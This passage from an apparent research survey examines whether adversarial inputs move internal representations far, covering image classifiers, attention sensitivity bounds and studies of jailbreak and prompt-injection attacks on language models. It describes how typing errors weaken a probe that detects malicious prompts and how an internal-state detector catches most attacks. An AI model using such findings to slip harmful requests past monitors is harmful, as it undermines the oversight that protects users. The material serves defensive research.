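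Fort also ran his own attack within the limit, on a stronger model that used all 54 layers, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the lower figures, because the models differ and a better attack might reduce his figure too. He argues that some successful attacks are not really errors. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the model that an altered image of a house showed a road and an altered image of the sea showed a mountain. But these were only two images, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own successful changes had no visible meaning.

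The layer vote can withstand an attack on the final answer alone, because most layers stay correct. But when the attack targets the average of all the layers' scores, one small change to the image can mislead enough layers to alter the vote. Neighbouring layers also tend to fail together, so the layers are less varied than their number suggests. If the early, middle and late layers act as three independent groups, the formula for averaging predicts that the shortest attack lengthens by a factor of only about 1.7, compared with 7.3 for 54 independent layers.

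The failure of the vote does not show how far the representations moved, because an attack on all the layers might move each layer's representation a long way, or only slightly in a direction that changes that layer's vote.

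## Internal change in language models

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a learned vector for each token and passes these vectors through its layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, so an input change can move the representation far at one token and hardly at all at others.

The hypothesis about images starts from a change too small to see, but text has no equivalent. Replacing a single character is visible, and it often gives the model a different token, whose vector may be far from the original token's.

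### What counts as a small change to text

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four conditions that researchers can impose on altered text instead of requiring the change to be invisible. The text may have to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, or look untampered with. In one of the paper's examples, changing "film" to "films" in a hostile review made a classifier label the review positive.

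Limiting the number of character edits permits different changes than requiring the meaning to stay the same. Replacing "film" with "movie" keeps the meaning but takes five character edits, while replacing "not" with "now" takes one edit and can reverse the meaning.

Counting edits to a text allows robustness guarantees like those for images. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. An insertion shifts every later character by one place, so comparing two representations position by position would match the wrong characters. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) therefore uses a distance that aligns the two sequences first, and calculates the most that one edit can change the margin of a convolutional text classifier. If the margin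 is 2.5 and each edit can lower it by at most 1, no two edits can change the label. On a collection of news articles, the method guaranteed a correct label against any single edit for 38.80% of texts, and against any two edits for 13.93%.

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether two published attacks that swap words for synonyms had preserved the text's meaning. The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 that stands for "agree". When they tightened one attack's limits to match human judgement and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Much of the original attack's success therefore came from texts whose meaning had changed or that had become ungrammatical.

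Attacks that replace words often limit the distance between the old word's vector and the new one's to keep their meanings similar. This is the closest equivalent of a limit on pixel changes, but word vectors are isolated points, so a small step from one usually ends at a vector that belongs to no word. Short distances also do not guarantee similar meanings. Both attacks that Morris and colleagues examined used vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart.

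### How attention can magnify a change

Most current language models are transformers, whose self-attention layers let each token take in information from the others. For each token, a layer scores every token in the text using dot products. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the layer outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. Changing one token therefore affects the output through both that token's vector and the weights.

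The second route has no fixed limit, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. Consider three tokens that are single numbers, 0, s and −s, and let the score for a pair be their product. The first token's scores are all 0, so it weights the three tokens equally and its output is 0. If its value rises slightly, weight moves from −s to s, and the output changes at a rate of

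(2s² + 1) ÷ 3

This rate is 1 when s is 1, 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100. When s is 10, raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to about 5.8. Because s has no upper limit, no finite Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. Kim and colleagues also designed a version that scores tokens by distance instead of dot product. This version has a finite constant for any given text length.

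In practice, the inputs to attention are limited. Normalisation layers rescale each token's vector, so its length cannot exceed some value R that depends on the model's parameters. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) adds that a real model has only finitely many possible inputs anyway. For texts of n tokens, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that the Lipschitz constant of one attention unit is at most

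√3 × ‖V‖ × √(‖A‖² × R⁴ × (4n + 1) + n)

Here A is the matrix that produces the scores, V is the matrix applied to the averaged vectors, and ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the text's length. For example, if all n tokens attend only to one token, moving that token by 1 can move every output by 1, so the total change has a Euclidean length of √n.

Castin and colleagues constructed inputs for which the gain grows at this rate. On real texts of up to 100 tokens, the gain in BERT, an early transformer, grew more slowly, roughly as the fourth root of n. At that rate, making a text four times as long raises the gain by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2. In GPT-2, the gain could grow faster than the square root of n, apparently because the model's token vectors were larger in longer texts.

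The dependence on length comes partly from adding up the changes at all tokens. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, measures the change only at the most affected token and obtains a bound that does not depend on length. The paper also shows that attention can remain sensitive when it focuses on a few tokens, because the sensitivity of the weights depends on how evenly they can be split into two groups. If p is one group's share in the most even split, the sensitivity is proportional to 4p(1 − p). This factor reaches its maximum of 1 when two tokens have half the weight each, and falls to 0.04 when one token has 99%. In three training runs, the average largest weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but the factor stayed close to its maximum for at least half of the sampled tokens in every layer checked.

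*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) also derives a bound that depends on the attention weights, and proposes a training penalty based on it. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried a stricter remedy, limiting the sensitivity of the whole model. Their 145-million-parameter model with a Lipschitz constant below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the upper bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. Like the product bound for AlexNet, this bound is a poor guide to typical behaviour. On one large batch of text, the largest activation in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

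All these bounds describe what attention could do to a small shift in its input vectors. Finding out what happens in practice requires measurements on altered text.

### What harmless rewording does inside a model

A single typing error can move a representation far. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard in 100 prompts and ran three language models on the results. At the mistyped token, the representation vector turned by 43° to 56° on average, with no consistent trend from early to late layers, while its length hardly changed. The effect faded quickly at later tokens. In the model they examined most closely, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

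The table shows how far different edits turned the vector in that model's last layer at the end of the message. For comparison, the vectors of unrelated prompts were 34.6° apart.

| Edit | Distance from the end, in tokens | Rotation | Share of the angle between unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 10% |
| Mistyped letter | 10 | 4.7° | 14% |
| Question mark changed to a full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 23% |
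| Question mark changed to an unusual character | 1 | 26.4° | 76% |

The position of an edit therefore matters as much as the kind of edit. Comparing the 43° to 56° at a mistyped token with the 34.6° also makes the typo's effect look larger than it should, because every message ends with the same marker, which makes the vectors there more alike.

The edits mostly preserved meaning, with a language model judge finding the same intent in 94.6% of the pairs of original and altered messages. But the resulting movements misled a linear probe that read the end-of-message vector to detect malicious prompts. At a 1% false alarm rate, an average of 3.3 typing errors per message lowered the probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. Reading the vector a few tokens later recovered almost all of the loss. Because harmless edits can also move the representation far at nearby tokens, a large displacement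 at one token is weak evidence of an attack.

Changes can also develop through the layers in a different order in language models than in image networks. In ordinary image networks, the representations of original and attacked images start out similar and diverge later. *TokDrift* (2025) compared representations in a 32-billion-parameter language model before and after harmless changes to the names and spacing in computer code. The cosine similarity was almost 0 at the first layer, rose in the middle layers and dropped again at the last. It started low largely because the edit replaces whole token vectors. A text change can therefore be large from the start without any growth, and the middle layers seem to remove part of it.

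Some harmless rewordings change a model's answer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) examined a few questions that a model answered correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. It applied the model's output layer to each intermediate representation to see which answer that representation favoured. The late layers increasingly favoured the correct answer with the original wording, but shifted towards the wrong answer with the paraphrase. This resembles the image networks in which probes could still read the true class until near the final layer. However, these are selected cases, and the output layer may read early representations poorly.

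*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave a small Llama model five wordings of the same counting task, whose correct answer was 10. The paper used the same method to read the top-ranked number from the representation entering a late layer.

| Wording | Number favoured before the late layer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
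| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| Two others | 8 | 8 |

The same intermediate reading could therefore come before a right or a wrong answer. The full representations may still have differed, because the method outputs only the leading number.

*Shadows in the Attention* (2025) reports that language models' internal representations drifted further from their starting point as text accumulated over several rounds, and that the risk of false statements rose with the drift. The drift levelled off after about five to seven rounds. The drift and the risk could both have risen simply because the context was getting longer, so the correlation does not show that drift causes errors.

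### Forty kinds of attack on five models

The largest of these studies is *MECHAUDIT-40* by Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026). It covers 40 published attack methods in eight categories, including reworded requests, manipulative conversations, instructions hidden in documents and tampering with the model's training. The researchers tested each method on five openly available models with between 3 and 20 billion parameters. For every combination of method and model, they paired 500 attacked runs with clean runs of the same task, for a total of 100,000 pairs. They kept the pairs in which the attack failed. In each run, they recorded every layer's vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer.

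The displacement was spread across many layers rather than concentrated in one. Cosine distance and relative displacement gave very similar results. The most affected layer varied between models. The displacement typically peaked 46% of the way through the Llama model, 62% through the DeepSeek model, and 91% to 95% through the other three. The broad spread is consistent with the finding that a few steps dominate in image networks, because one large gain can produce a displacement that persists through many later layers.

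Guo and colleagues also built a detector from these internal patterns. It caught 81.1% of attacks by methods absent from its training, while flagging 0.70% of harmless prompts. Attacks therefore tend to produce unusual internal states, which supports a version of the claim that they move representations far. But a classifier given only fragments of the text caught 92.7%, although it missed some methods completely. The text of many attacked prompts is itself unusual, so it is unsurprising that their internal states are too. The tests did not include attackers who tried to evade the detector.

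Displacement did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Across 40,640 runs, a score based on the displacement profile ranked a successful attack above a failed one from the same method and model at best 51.2% of the time on familiar models and 51.8% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. To catch 95% of the successes, the score would have had to flag about 90% of the failures as well. Pooling all the runs raised the result to 65.6%, but only because the displacement profile helps identify the method and model, and success rates differ between them.

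This is strong evidence that the size of the displacement at the end of the prompt does not determine whether such attacks work. It includes the comparison with failed attacks that many detection studies on images lack. It does not rule out an internal cause, because the score summarized distances and discarded most information about direction. Automatic judges also labelled open-ended answers as successes or failures, and their errors would push the result towards 50%.

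The typing-error results suggest another reason for caution. Both studies measured vectors near the end of the prompt, where recent tokens have the most influence. An attack that changes the last few words may therefore appear to cause a larger displacement than one that changes the beginning, regardless of which attack works better.

### Attacked instructions and misclassified images

In language models, how far an attack moves the internal representations does not predict whether it succeeds. Displacement is similarly separate from label change in image classifiers, but the two results concern different questions.

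| | Misclassified image | Attacked instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | Too small for people to notice | Often whole sentences or conversations |
| Appropriate internal response | Almost none | Often a large one, because the text has changed |
| What counts as an error | The wrong class has the highest score | The answer breaks a rule that depends on the type of attack |
| What the attack must overcome | One margin between two scores | A series of choices, one for each token of the answer |

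When an image is altered slightly, any large change in the network's internal representation is suspicious because the picture still shows the same thing. But a language model should represent a long, strange request differently from a plain one, even if it refuses the strange one. Large internal changes are therefore easier to find with adversarial requests than with adversarial images, and they are weaker evidence of vulnerability.

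The claim that large internal changes cause adversarial examples is also harder to test in language models. An image classifier's label follows directly from its last representation, but a language model's answer may be hundreds of tokens long, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A slight early difference can therefore determine whether the model refuses or gives a harmful answer. Five of the 40 methods also alter the model itself, so the internal change they produce does not come from the prompt alone.

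A review whose predicted label changes after a synonym swap that people consider harmless would be a closer match to a misclassified image. The classifier has fixed classes and a measurable margin, and the correct label stays the same. Researchers could check whether swaps that change the prediction move the representation further than equally small swaps at the same position that leave it unchanged.
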